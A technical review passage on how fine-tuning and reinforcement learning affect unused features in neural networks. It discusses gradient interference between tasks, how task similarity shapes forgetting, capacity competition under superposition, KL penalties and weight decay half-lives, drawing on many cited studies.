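To separate fading from readout misalignment, Masip and colleagues rebuilt the old output layers to point along the features' current vectors. If misalignment were the main problem, this should have restored performance. Performance recovered for the first task, which shared features with the second, but improved only marginally for the others. They concluded that fading was the dominant cause. But they built the new layers from crosscoder vectors instead of training them on labelled images, and trained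 layers might have recovered more.

The damage was also concentrated near the output, while features in two earlier layers gained capacity during training. In one example, a feature for flat surfaces faded from the last layer after the first task, but by the fifth task a feature for what looks like the same concept was important in a middle layer. A feature that has faded from one layer may therefore still be available in another.

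Masip and colleagues call these results preliminary, with good reason. The network was tiny, and crosscoder features only approximate those of the model. The crosscoder's training objective also penalises long feature vectors, which could exaggerate fading. When they repeated the experiment with a single output layer for all classes, feature lengths fell less sharply and overlap became more of a problem. Fading may therefore dominate only in one training arrangement.

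### Irrelevant shapes, textures and colours

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured directly whether training suppresses irrelevant features or just ignores them. They generated images of objects that varied independently in shape, texture and colour, and trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to recognise one of these properties. They then froze each network and trained linear decoders to recover all three properties from its upper layers.

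Hermann and Lampinen used untrained networks as a baseline. A decoder could identify colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, even when the network's weights were random. In another dataset, each image showed a large letter made up of small copies of a different letter, and decoders for untrained networks identified either letter with over 60% accuracy, against 4.3% by chance. Training made the target property easier to decode, unless accuracy was already at ceiling, and made the other properties harder to decode, though still above chance. The other properties were therefore partly suppressed, which neither pure neglect nor complete pruning would produce.

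Irrelevant properties were easiest to recover from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and became harder to recover in layers closer to the output. The untrained networks showed the same decline from layer to layer, so the decline alone is not evidence that pruning starts at the output and works backwards.

Training can weaken even a relevant feature if another feature makes it redundant. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, AlexNet came to represent colour almost perfectly, while shape became harder to decode from two of its layers than it had been before training. This fits the gradient calculation, because once the network has used colour to remove the error, little gradient remains to support shape.

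These experiments are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. The networks started from random weights, so the baseline features were by-products of the architecture and had no established readouts. Training lasted 90 epochs and included weight decay, which may account for some of the suppression. Linear decoders may also have missed information that a network had rearranged.

### Imitation and reward

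So far the model has had a specific target for every input, as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A reward for correct answers is less specific, because many answers to the same question can earn the full reward even if they differ in wording, length or side remarks.

Suppose an answer consists of content c, which determines the reward R(c), and style s, which does not. The model first chooses content with probability π(c) and then style with probability π(s|c). Its expected reward is Σ_c π(c)R(c), which does not contain the style probabilities. Policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient of this quantity by averaging the reward times the gradient of the log-probability of sampled answers. The style part of that average is

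Σ_c π(c)R(c) Σ_s π(s|c)∇log π(s|c) = Σ_c π(c)R(c) ∇Σ_s π(s|c) = 0

The last step holds because the style probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting a baseline from R(c) does not change the result, because the difference still does not depend on style.

Imitation pushes a model toward the style frequencies in its demonstrations. If the model uses style s with probability π(s|c) and the demonstrations use it with frequency q(s|c), the cross-entropy gradient on that style's score is proportional to π(s|c) − q(s|c), which is zero only when the two are equal. Suppose a model writes "4" and "four" equally often, while 90% of the demonstrations use "four". Imitation raises the score of "four" and lowers that of "4" until the frequencies match, whereas a reward for correctness pushes neither score on average.

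This difference carries over to features, because a feature's update contains the output error as a factor. In the word problem about Ann's deleted files, a model might remark that the deletion is permanent. If the demonstrations never include such remarks, each mismatch between the model's predictions and the demonstrations produces an error that updates the features behind the remark. But when only the final number is rewarded and the remark does not affect it, an exact policy gradient has no component that specifically makes the remark more or less likely.

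When an irrelevant feature affects correctness, a reward prunes it only where the model already tends to succeed. Suppose a model picks the right one of two answers with probability sigmoid(m + c·x), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), m is its general tendency to be right, and x is irrelevant and equally often 1 and −1. If m = 2, the model is right 88% of the time with c = 0 but only 74% with c = 2, so the policy gradient shrinks c. If m = −2, the model is right 12% of the time with c = 0 and 26% with c = 2, so the policy gradient increases c. Training with cross-entropy on the correct answer would shrink c in both cases.

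### Why neutral choices can still drift

A zero gradient on style alone does not keep style fixed, because the same weights usually affect content and style. Suppose a model has a separate score for each complete answer and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The exact policy gradient on the score of answer y is

π(y)(R(y) − R̄)

where R̄ is the expected reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 and all other answers are wrong, so R̄ is 0.6. The scores rise by 0.16η and 0.08η. The reward is indifferent between the two answers, yet the likelier one pulls ahead as a side effect of making correct answers more likely overall. The drift slows as R̄ approaches 1, and there is none if the two answers start out equally likely.

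Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the corresponding result for GRPO. With K sampled answers and an advantage A⁺ for correct ones, the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers is

η·A⁺·K·(π(y₁) − π(y₂))

In a small simulation with three correct outputs, the one that was most likely at the start came to dominate. This happened even when all three started out equally likely, because random sampling gave one output a slight lead and later updates amplified it. An answer with a probability far below 1/K rarely appears in a sample, so it has little chance of recovering. Lochab and colleagues measured output probabilities, and a model that has stopped giving an answer may still represent the features behind it. Still, their result rules out the simple claim that rewards don't affect neutral behaviour.

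### Learning a teacher's style

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) tests how imitation and reward differ when every demonstration is correct. A model answers a yes-or-no question with one of several tokens. Half the tokens mean yes and half mean no, so the choice within each half is a matter of style. The tasks share a rule for the right answer but use different prompts, and the teachers prefer different tokens. The researchers compare SFT on the teachers' answers with reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), which rewards any token with the right meaning.

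For the same model and prompt, the two methods change the meaning part of the weights in the same direction, and the RFT step equals the SFT step times the probability of a correct answer. They differ on style. If the model starts with no style preferences, RFT with exact gradients never creates any. SFT shifts the weights of token a in each step by an average of

(η/2)(ρ(a) − 1/M)μ

plus a part along the direction that determines the right answer. Here ρ(a) is the frequency with which the teacher uses the token among the M tokens of the same meaning, and μ is the mean of the task's prompts. With two tokens and a teacher that uses one of them 99% of the time, the favoured token moves by 0.245ημ.

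Such a shift can make the model give wrong answers. The model outputs the highest-scoring token, and on prompts that lie far along μ, the shift can raise a strongly favoured token's score above that of every token with the correct meaning. Liang and colleagues prove that this happens for a limited period of training if μ is not zero and the teacher's preference is stronger for one answer than for the other. In a numerical example, SFT started with no errors on either the old task or the new one. After about 800 steps on the new task, it made errors on 13.4% of the old task's prompts and 19.4% of the new task's. After a million steps, the error rates had fallen to 1.25% and 1.81%, because the meaning part had grown large enough to outweigh the style shift, which was still present. RFT made no errors at any point.

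Control experiments support this explanation. When teachers used all correct tokens equally often, or when the prompts had mean zero, the gap in average behaviour disappeared. Sampling weakens the guarantee for RFT, as expected from the derivation. A single rewarded token rises relative to its synonyms. These shifts average to zero at first, but each one creates a preference that later updates can amplify. Averaging over more sampled answers brought the results closer to those with exact gradients.

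The study confirms the derivation for a model that starts with no style preferences, but a pretrained language model has many. It also trains only the output weights and keeps each prompt's representation fixed, so it shows that imitating a style can misalign readouts but does not test whether imitation would also make feature vectors fade.

### What a KL penalty adds

Developers can give reward-neutral choices a target by penalising KL divergence from the original model π₀. The objective then becomes the expected reward minus β_KL times the divergence, where β_KL sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the standard solution:

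π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β_KL)

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. A model that originally wrote "4" in 70% of its correct answers and "four" in 30% should therefore keep that split, whereas without the KL penalty every split is equally good. Noisy training may not reach this optimum, however. Lochab and colleagues cite an analysis by Gai and colleagues (2025) in which training with a KL penalty still amplified imbalances among correct answers.

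The protection weakens quickly when rewards differ. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the same formula to whole problem-solving strategies. If two equally common strategies succeed 95% and 90% of the time and β_KL is 0.01, the optimum favours the better one by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A habit that lowers accuracy even slightly can therefore almost vanish from the model's behaviour despite the penalty.

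When an active feature affects only style, the reward does not depend on how strongly the feature influences the output, but the penalty adds a gradient that pulls this influence back towards its original level. The penalty depends only on outputs for the training prompts, so it does not protect a feature that neither those prompts nor the model's answers activate. It also allows the feature vectors to change, as long as the readouts change with them to keep the output probabilities the same.

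## Interference and competition for capacity in shared weights

Training can damage a feature that has nothing to do with the new task if both depend on the same weights. Let f(x′) be an output of the network on an input x′ that does not occur in training, for instance the score of "Rome" after "The capital of Italy is". One small step of gradient descent on the training loss L changes this output by about

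Δf(x′) ≈ −η ∇f(x′)·∇L

The dot product, called the gradient overlap, is large when training makes large changes to weights that strongly affect f(x′). The formula has no term for whether f(x′) is useful.

The change can also be an improvement. For the training material, the same expansion gives a change in loss of −η∇L·∇L, which is never positive, as *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) points out. For a loss L′ on other material, the change is −η∇L′·∇L, so L′ falls if the two gradients roughly agree and rises if they oppose each other. Such agreement may explain why Shi and colleagues' model got better at science questions after training on mathematics.

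For a single weight matrix W, the overlap splits into two factors. If the layer receives the activation a and the error signal δ arrives at its output, the gradient on W is the matrix δaᵀ. The output f(x′) has a gradient of the same form, δ′a′ᵀ, and the dot product of the two is

(δ·δ′)(a·a′)

A training example therefore changes f(x′) through this matrix only if its activations and error signals both overlap with those of x′. Under superposition, feature vectors are not all perpendicular, so a feature that is inactive throughout training can still overlap with the training activations.

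### How small overlaps add up

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 1/64 for a layer with 4,096 dimensions. If the error signals are random too, the gradient overlap in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is typically about 1/64 × 1/64, or 1/4,096, of the overlap between two identical examples, so one step on unrelated data barely changes f(x′).

Fine-tuning takes many steps, and their total effect on an unrelated output depends on whether the individual shifts have the same sign. Suppose each step shifts the output by 1/64 of a unit. After 10,000 steps, the shifts add up to about √10,000/64, or 1.6 units, if their signs are random, and to 10,000/64, or 156 units, if their signs are all the same. The signs are more likely to match when the dataset is narrow, because its examples resemble each other and produce similar weight updates.

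A theorem in *Memorization Sinks* (2025) covers a case where the shifts are in the same direction. A network takes a gradient step on a sequence it is memorising, then m steps on other sequences. Over those m steps, the score of the memorised sequence's correct next token falls by at least an amount proportional to m and to the similarity of the neuron activations. Linear growth makes sense because cross-entropy lowers the score of every token that does not come next, and the memorised token will usually be among them.

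The formula describes one small step. Su and Zhang (2026) tested how far such estimates hold over a whole run in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* They fine-tuned language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on new facts and tracked the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most probable wrong answer for each of 64 old facts. They used LoRA, which leaves the original matrices unchanged and trains small additions to them. They estimated how sensitive each gap was to changes in the weights by changing the weights slightly.

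The estimates were excellent for small weight changes, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998, but only when the changes followed the facts' own gradients. Along random directions, the gaps moved by less than the numerical noise of the computation, and the correlation was 0.057. Five preregistered predictions of forgetting also failed on new data. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as any for which the estimates had been checked.

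Sensitivities also change during a run. Su and Zhang derived a bound on each fact's chance of being forgotten, and a simplified version that ignores these changes failed on 34 facts across 112 conditions. For all 34, the change in sensitivity was large enough to cover the whole gap. All these results are for plain gradient descent over 40 to 80 steps. Under Adam, responses stopped being proportional to the nudges after about ten steps, so gradient overlap at the start of an ordinary fine-tuning run helps predict the early steps but not the outcome.

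### Why moderately similar tasks interfere most

One might expect the most foreign task to do the most harm. A linear model with a single old fact shows why it need not. The old fact is that the unit input u has the output 1, and the weights are w = u. The new task requires the output 1 for another unit input v, whose cosine with u is c. The model currently outputs c for v, so its error is 1 − c, and gradient descent removes the error by adding (1 − c)v to the weights. The old output changes by

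c(1 − c)

Learning a new fact does not damage the old one if their inputs do not overlap (c = 0), and there is nothing to learn if the inputs are identical (c = 1). The damage peaks at c = 0.5, where the inputs overlap enough for updates to affect the old fact and differ enough for updates to be necessary. If c is negative, the tasks conflict and the damage can be even larger.

Experiments with neural networks mostly find that forgetting is worst when tasks are moderately similar. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) blended a dissimilar second task with data from the original task in varying proportions and found the most forgetting at intermediate blends. A dissimilar task caused less forgetting only if the network also represented it as dissimilar. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) lists several earlier studies with the same pattern. The evidence is limited,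 however. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that few researchers have looked at similarity at all, that most work on forgetting concerns supervised learning, and that the results of an early study from 2013 varied with the activation function.

The effect of task similarity on forgetting also depends on how many weights the model has relative to the data. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact expected forgetting for linear regression on two tasks, where the second is a random rotation of the first. When the model had far more weights than the data required, forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity. When it had barely enough weights to fit the data, forgetting fell as the tasks became more alike. The second result is expected, because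 data that span nearly every direction determine nearly all the weights, so the model keeps only what the old solution shares with the new one.

A large language model trained on a few thousand problems has far more weights than it needs to fit them. By this reasoning, mathematics training should do the most damage to skills that are similar to mathematics but not the same, such as arithmetic under a different convention, and less damage to knowledge about sent emails.

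### Which features get room in a crowded layer

Interference of this kind needs only shared weights. A separate worry is that a layer has limited room and that useful features crowd out idle ones. Elhage and colleagues studied this with a network that compresses many features into a few dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. The loss weights the squared error on feature i by an importance I_i. For a purely linear network it has approximately the form

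L ≈ Σ_i I_i(1 − ‖φ_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j(φ_i·φ_j)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is the loss caused by overlap between them. In the linear case, representing more features than there are dimensions always increases the second sum by more than it reduces the first. Adding a ReLU to the output changes this because it removes negative cross-talk, so two features can share a line by pointing in opposite directions.

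With two features and only one dimension, we can calculate how importance and frequency decide the outcome. Suppose the features have importances I₁ and I₂, are active independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and have the value 1 when active. If they share the dimension in this way, the network misses both whenever both are active, so the expected loss is (I₁ + I₂)p₁p₂. If the network drops feature 2 and always guesses its average, the expected loss is I₂p₂(1 − p₂). The table sets I₁ to 1.

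| Feature 2 | p₁ | p₂ | I₂ | Cost of sharing | Cost of dropping feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important, rarely active | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Important, often active | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Active but irrelevant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Silent | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features can share capacity only if they are rarely active. An active but irrelevant feature brings no benefit and occasionally cancels out a useful one, so removing it lowers the loss. A feature that is never active adds nothing to the layer's activations, so it doesn't interfere with other features whether or not it shares capacity with them, and removing it wouldn't lower the loss.

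If later layers still have a readout for the silent feature, active features that overlap with this readout can trigger it by mistake. Where these false activations affect the reward, training will correct them, and it can do so by changing the readout. The toy network hides the distinction between encoding a feature and reading it because it uses the same vector for both.

A silent feature can nevertheless lose capacity without changing. Suppose two useful features, A and B, point in opposite directions along one axis of a two-dimensional layer, while a silent feature K has the other axis to itself. Their allocated capacities, which measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself, are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If the new task often activates A and B together, the loss falls when B rotates onto the second axis. The capacities are then 1 for A and 0.5 each for B and K. K's vector is unchanged,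 but a later layer can no longer distinguish K from B. So a useful feature takes capacity from a silent one only when the useful features interfere with each other, and it does so by moving onto the silent feature's axis rather than by removing that feature.

Scherlis and colleagues derive that in the best allocation, a little more capacity would lower the loss at the same rate, λ, for every feature that has part of a dimension. Features for which the rate stays above λ get a full dimension, and features for which it starts below λ get none. In their toy model, the target is a weighted sum of squared features. A feature with weight v gets a full dimension if v exceeds λ and nothing if v is below 2λ/(k − 1), where k is the feature's kurtosis, which is high for rarely active features. With k = 21, a feature gets no capacity if v is below a tenth of λ, and 0.44 of a dimension if v is half of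 λ. If a new task makes some features more valuable, λ rises, and features just above the lower threshold lose their capacity.

The result describes only an ideal end state, although it sounds like active pruning of whatever the task does not need. It also does not cover silent features, because all features in this model have the same variance and so all are active.

How wide a layer has to be before every feature fits is the subject of Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*. They trained the network of Elhage and colleagues with 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were active at a time. In narrow layers the features split into two groups, one with vectors of normal length and one with vectors close to zero, although nothing distinguished the features beforehand. As the layer widened, more features joined the represented group until all of them belonged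 to it. The critical width grows as

m* ~ E·log(n/E)

where n is the total number of features and E the average number active at once. For n = 10,000 and E = 50 this is about 265, up to a constant factor. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the frequent ones were more likely to have a vector and had longer ones, and it took a wider layer to fit the rest.

The number of dimensions a layer needs grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. If the constant factor is 1, a layer with 4,096 dimensions can represent a million features as long as at most about 550 are active at once. Mathematics problems probably activate fewer different features than general text does, so moving from pretraining to a narrow task should reduce crowding in a layer. The formula assumes that features occur independently, which is not true of real text.

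### What training leaves in place

A trained language model contains many connections that serve no purpose. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) computed the direct effect of every token and internal feature on every other part of a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. All these connections pass through a layer with only 256 dimensions, so training cannot set them independently. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

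Turner and colleagues measured how much each connection changes the model's output probabilities and, for samples of connections, whether it raises or lowers the loss. The connection to "utions" is harmful, but other parts of the model counteract it so reliably that it has about a thousandth of the effect of the most effective connections from "IN". In general, the connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, and the harmful ones had at most a tenth of the effect of the most effective helpful ones. Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss, which was about 3.3, by only 0.01.

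After nearly 12,000 steps of gradient descent directly on its loss, without weight decay, this model still had harmful connections that barely affected its output. This counts against the idea that training removes whatever is useless. A feature that stays inactive during a mathematics task affects the output even less than "utions" does. But the model was tiny and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed more of the harmful connections.

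### Three accounts of forgotten facts

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct comparison between capacity and overlap. A language model fine-tuned on facts it did not know starts to give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. Accuracy on a separate, held-out set of known facts rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts, and levelled off once it had learned them.

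When the training set contained only known facts, held-out accuracy ended at 95.8%, so the damage came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself or the lack of rehearsal. Training only the attention layers also kept held-out accuracy high, at 93.1%, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The first is behavioural. Training on unknown facts teaches the model to answer whether or not it has learned the relevant fact, so any unknown facts should do the same harm. The second is that capacity is limited and new facts displace old ones, so the damage should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. The third is that representations overlap, so the damage should be limited to old facts whose representations resemble those of the new ones.

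To separate these, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all of them in every condition. With a million name-like places, accuracy on the held-out facts fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than 4 points.

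The behavioural account cannot explain the difference, because the model started with equally little knowledge of both kinds of place. A general shortage of capacity cannot explain it either, since a million identifiers need as many entries as a million names. To test the effect of overlap more finely, Kaplan and colleagues made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a name with fragments of identifiers. They measured each kind's similarity to real cities in the original model's last layer, then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

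| New place names | Average cosine with real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The representations of the held-out places moved accordingly. In a middle layer, all conditions produced a shift of about 5% during the first pass through the data, as the model learned the format. Learning identifiers did not increase this shift, but learning name-like places raised it to 11%.

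Their explanation treats the model as a memory that stores each fact by linking a key, the representation of the place, to the direction of its answer. Learning that the place j belongs to the country a changes the score of a country y for an old place h by

η · (u_y·(u_a − ū)) · (k_j·k_h)

where the k's are keys, the u's are answer directions and ū is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. This is the product of error overlap and activation overlap from the single-matrix case. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of Greece for Milan in proportion to the similarity of the two names. Over M new facts, these effects partly cancel out, and their spread grows with the square root of M times the average squared overlap. An old fact is lost when a wrong country overtakes the right one, so facts with a large initial lead are safer.

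The ordering in the table fits this account, but the sizes do not. With the cosines above, a million identifiers have an accumulated squared overlap of about 200,000, against about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places, yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. Cosines in the last layer probably include a large component that nearly all inputs share and that has little to do with which facts interfere with each other. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the account predicts orderings. They also allow that the old facts may still be in the model, with the interference damaging their recall.

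The success of one remedy, self-distillation, supports the overlap account. It uses a KL penalty to keep the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy. This cut the loss on held-out facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned the new facts almost as well. In the test with 10,000 name-like places, a penalty of comparable strength on the distance between the weights helped little. The total distance the weights move evidently matters less than whether they move in directions that change the answers to old questions.

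Training on ordinary instruction data interferes less than training on a million invented cities. After the model was trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses, its held-out accuracy was 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run but only 2.6 points below its starting level.

### Learning rate and overtraining

The learning rate used in fine-tuning affects how much a model forgets, even when the final loss on the new task is the same. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter language models on conversations, using a range of learning rates. Among versions that had reached the same training loss, those trained with higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the original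 model.

A run with large steps rotates its representations more before reaching a given loss, because larger steps produce more rotation per unit of improvement. Rofin and colleagues found that, along the direction of an update, rotation grows roughly in proportion to step size, while each further increase in step size lowers the loss by less. For example, if a step of size s lowers the loss by s − ½s² and rotates the representations by s, a step of 0.2 produces about 1.1 units of rotation per unit of improvement, and a step of 1 produces 2.

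They reproduced the effect in a small network that multiplies each of 100 input features by a product of two weights, as in the earlier example a·b·x. Pretraining had given the network some features the new task needed and some it did not. Both kinds largely survived training with small steps, but large steps removed much of the unneeded kind. The removed features must have been active in the new data, since inactive features get zero gradient. The learning rate therefore helps determine whether gradient descent neglects or removes features that are active but uninformative.

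Rofin and colleagues use this to explain catastrophic overtraining, which Springer and colleagues described in 2025. A model with more pretraining performs better before fine-tuning but can perform worse after it. One possible reason is limited capacity, since a model that has fitted its pretraining data more fully must give up more of that fit to learn anything else. But capacity alone cannot explain the forgetting, because the same model forgets different amounts at different learning rates while fitting the new data equally well.

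Rofin and colleagues link forgetting to sharpness, the curvature of the loss around the current weights. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle in sharper regions, where a step of the same size overshoots more. In SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, sharpness and later forgetting both rose abruptly when the rate began to fall. The timing is suggestive, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models with one to three billion parameters. Their comparison also uses loss on the training data, so it does not show whether the gentler runs performed equally well on new conversations.

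### Strong features and weak ones

Overlap endangers some features more than others. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, trained small networks on a series of artificial tasks, each with its own features, and tracked the length of every feature vector and its overlap with the others. They then fitted an equation for how fast a vector grows or shrinks. Vectors that were short and overlapped heavily with others shrank fastest, while long vectors resisted shrinking even under heavy overlap. Rarer features overlapped more, as toy models of superposition predict, but did not necessarily fade.

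This agrees with the memory account of Kaplan and colleagues, in which a fact with a large lead can absorb more interference. It suggests that knowledge a model saw thousands of times in pretraining, such as the permanence of deletion, is safer than a detail it saw twice. However, the experiment did not test idle features, because the networks kept revisiting a sample of old examples, so the old features never went entirely unused. The fitted equation is also a flexible description of the data and does not demonstrate a cause.

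### Whether narrow fine-tuning runs out of room

The identifier experiment is good evidence that it does not. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned a million arbitrary facts and lost at most 4 points on the old ones. Each new fact picks one of 200 countries, which takes less than eight bits, so the new facts total under eight million bits. Rewarding correct algebra in a model that can already solve many of the problems probably requires the model to store less new information.

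Studies of pruning in the engineering sense, where researchers delete weights from a finished network, also find spare capacity. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, trained image classifiers of different widths and removed the smallest weights until accuracy dropped by 5%. Networks with more weights than they needed could usually lose around half or more. But wider networks also needed more weights. A fully connected network five times the standard width needed 32% of its weights, although 6% would have equaled the number the standard network needed. Networks tend to spread a task over whatever weights are available, so learning a new task can interfere with old features even when the network had enough capacity to keep them separate.

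Interference is therefore the more likely danger in narrow fine-tuning, and the experiment of Kaplan and colleagues shows how easily one could mistake it for pruning. In their main run, the model ended with 99.0% accuracy on known facts that were in the training set and 78.0% on known facts that were not. The new facts presumably disturbed both groups, but training repaired only the group it included. Only the unused knowledge declined, as it would under pruning, but nothing in the procedure targeted it.

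The model stopped forgetting the old facts once it had learned the new ones, even though the old ones were still unused. It hardly forgot unused facts when there was nothing new to learn or when the new facts looked different. Describing this forgetting as pruning would therefore lead to wrong predictions. The term fits better when removing the feature itself lowers the training loss, as with an active but irrelevant feature that shares a dimension with a useful one.

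## Weight decay, gradient noise and long training

Unlike the mechanisms covered so far, weight decay can weaken a feature that no gradient reaches. Developers usually apply it through AdamW, a version of Adam that keeps the decay separate from the gradient step. For a weight θ, *Collaborative Parameter Learning* writes the update as

θ ← θ − η·(m̂/(√v̂ + ε) + λθ)

Here m̂ and v̂ are running averages of the gradient and its square, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of the decay. If the gradient has been zero since the run began, m̂ is zero and only the decay remains:

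θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ

After T steps the weight has shrunk to (1 − ηλ)^T of its original value, which is very nearly e^(−ηλT). Its half-life in steps is therefore

ln 2/(ηλ)

If the learning rate changes during the run, the sum of the rates over all steps replaces ηT.

With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, typical values for pretraining, the half-life is about 23,000 steps. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which raises the half-life to about 6.9 million steps at the same λ. A run of 3,000 steps then removes 0.03% of the weight.

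### What published recipes imply

The table below applies this formula to four stages of training. The pretraining recipe is from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which trains a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from scratch. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives recipes for later stages of training a model the same size, including mid-training, a shorter continuation of pretraining on selected data. The reinforcement learning recipe is from *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which applies GRPO to Qwen2.5-3B. A weight is idle if its gradient is zero throughout the stage. The figures do not account for warm-up.

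| Stage | Source | η | λ | Steps | Half-life in steps | Removed from an idle weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.033 | 95,368 | 53,000 | 72% |
| Mid-training | *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, falling to 0 | 0.1 | 23,852 | 93,000 at the initial rate | 8.5% |
| SFT | *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* | 3 × 10⁻⁵, falling to 0 | 0 | any number | none | 0 |
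| RLVR | *Rate or Fate?* | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1,410 | 6.9 million | 0.014% |

Decay removes about 5,000 times as much in the pretraining run as in the reinforcement learning run. It is even weaker in other reinforcement learning recipes. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) uses the same learning rate for GRPO but sets λ to 0.01, which gives a half-life of 69 million steps. The reinforcement learning stages in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* use that λ with half the learning rate, which doubles the half-life.

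Supervised fine-tuning often uses no weight decay. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets the decay coefficient λ to zero, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) lowers it from 0.1 in pretraining to 10⁻⁷ in fine-tuning. A long run with strong decay could noticeably shrink an idle weight. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes SFT on 47.6 billion tokens in batches of a million, at a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. If such a run lasted 48,000 steps at a constant rate with λ = 0.1, it would remove 11% of an idle weight. However, developers have little reason to use strong decay at this stage. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that varying λ in fine-tuning made only a small and noisy difference to the loss.

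Pretraining is long enough for weight decay to have a large effect. The first pretraining stage of OLMo 2 1B lasted 1,907,359 steps, which is more than 80 half-lives at the ordinary values above. A weight that was idle throughout would shrink to almost nothing, so a pretrained model's features are mostly ones that the data kept refreshing. In the table's pretraining recipe, each step covers about 2.1 million tokens. A detail that appears once every 110 billion tokens would lose half its strength between appearances if it depended on weights that nothing else refreshed.

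Decay can be much stronger when developers repeat a small dataset many times. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that a 30-million-parameter model then needed a λ as high as 1.6, which makes the half-life one sixteenth of what it is at 0.1 with the same learning rate. Developers also exempt some weights from decay. *Olmo 3* (2025), for instance, applies none to the embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, so the vector of a token that never appears does not shrink.

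### When the simple formula misleads

The formula assumes that the decay bypasses Adam's rescaling. An older method adds the penalty ½λθ² to the loss, which makes the decay part of the gradient. An idle weight has no other gradient, so Adam rescales the decay to a full-sized step, and the weight shrinks by about η per step however small λ is. At η = 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.02 would lose 15% in 3,000 steps, compared with 0.03% when the decay bypasses the rescaling. *Rate or Fate?* lists its optimiser only as Adam, and the table assumes that the decay is separate from the gradient. With the older method, a weight of 0.02 would lose 7% over that paper's run.

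A feature's influence on the output usually depends on several weights multiplied in sequence. If a path multiplies k idle weights, its strength falls as (1 − ηλ)^(kT), so its half-life is k times shorter. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses the whole-network version of this relation, in which multiplying every weight by c in a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases multiplies the output by c^κ. This effect is weaker in transformers, because each layer adds its result to a running total that later layers read directly, so a feature can pass many layers without being multiplied by their weights. Even a path through 100 idle weights would lose only 1.4% of its strength in the reinforcement learning run in the table.

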